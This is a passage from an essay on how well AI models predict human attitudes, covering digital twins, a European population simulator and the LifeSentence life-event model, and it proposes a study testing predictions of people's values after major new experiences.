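Yudkowsky expected populations to be easier to predict than individuals, and the digital twins allow a rough check. Peng and colleagues compared the average twin's answer with the average person's for each outcome. The typical difference was about a third of a standard deviation, roughly as far off as an average from ten randomly chosen people would be. Many of the twins' errors were in the same direction, so averaging more than a thousand twins improved accuracy much less than it should have in principle.

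Models designed to predict whole populations seem to do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that was trained without interviews or records of individuals. On opinion surveys, its predictions would have matched the real results if about 6 percent of respondents had answered differently. It also predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3 percent of the time, counting a prediction of no change as half right.

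For a yes-or-no question that 80 percent of people answer yes, a 6 percent error would mean predicting 74 or 86 percent. Yudkowsky's example allowed an error of 2 points in either direction, with 99 percent confidence. The gap is not huge, and better models may close it. But these surveys came from the same families as those in the model's training data, and they measured what people think now. For an extrapolation, the model would have to predict what people would think after experiences they had not had.

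### Predicting people after new experiences

None of these studies of individual models tested whether a model can predict how a person's attitudes will change after a particular new experience. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) come closer in *LifeSentence*, which predicts the next event in a person's life. They trained a language model on records of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey. Each record lists events such as finishing school, marrying, having a child and falling ill. Given part of a record, the model correctly predicted both the type of the next event and the person's age at the time in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent for the best of the older methods.

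This is impressive, but predicting that a woman will have a child at 31 is different from predicting what she will care about at 33. The survey also recorded people's satisfaction with their lives, so researchers could use it to test how people rate their lives after a birth or an illness. But they couldn't tell from a satisfaction score whether a mother had changed her mind about her career or had slept badly that month.

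*LifeSentence* is also relevant to questions about the order of experiences. When Liu and colleagues removed the dates and shuffled the events in a life, the model put two randomly chosen events in the right order more than 90 percent of the time. Some orders are fixed, since nobody can divorce before marrying. But the result also suggests that most people have their major experiences in similar orders, so records of real lives may contain little evidence about what would happen if someone had them in an unusual order.

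A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could interview several hundred people shortly before they have a first child, undergo a planned amputation or begin a long stay in a monastery. They would use a model to predict what each person would value and how they would rate their life two years later, then compare the predictions with what people report at that point.

The predictions would need to beat more than random guessing. One comparison would be the person's own forecast, but such forecasts can be badly wrong, as they were when healthy people imagined dialysis. A harder test would be the average answer of similar people who had already been through the experience. If the model only matched that average, it would be no more useful to Fred than a survey of monks. The researchers would also need to follow similar people who did not have the experience, since people change a little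 over two years anyway.

The model must not have been trained on the outcomes it is asked to predict. This is a problem for tests based on past events, because a language model's training data may include thousands of accounts of what lockdown did to people. Interviewing people before the experience and waiting two years avoids the problem, because the model would make its predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

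If a model passed such a test, that would be good evidence that an AI can predict verdicts on new experiences without simulating anyone in detail. But the experiences in the test would be new only to the participants. Parents, amputees and monks have described their lives for centuries, and the model would have been trained on many of those descriptions. For an experience that no human has had, the model would have no descriptions to learn from, and the researchers could not ask anyone whether its prediction was right.
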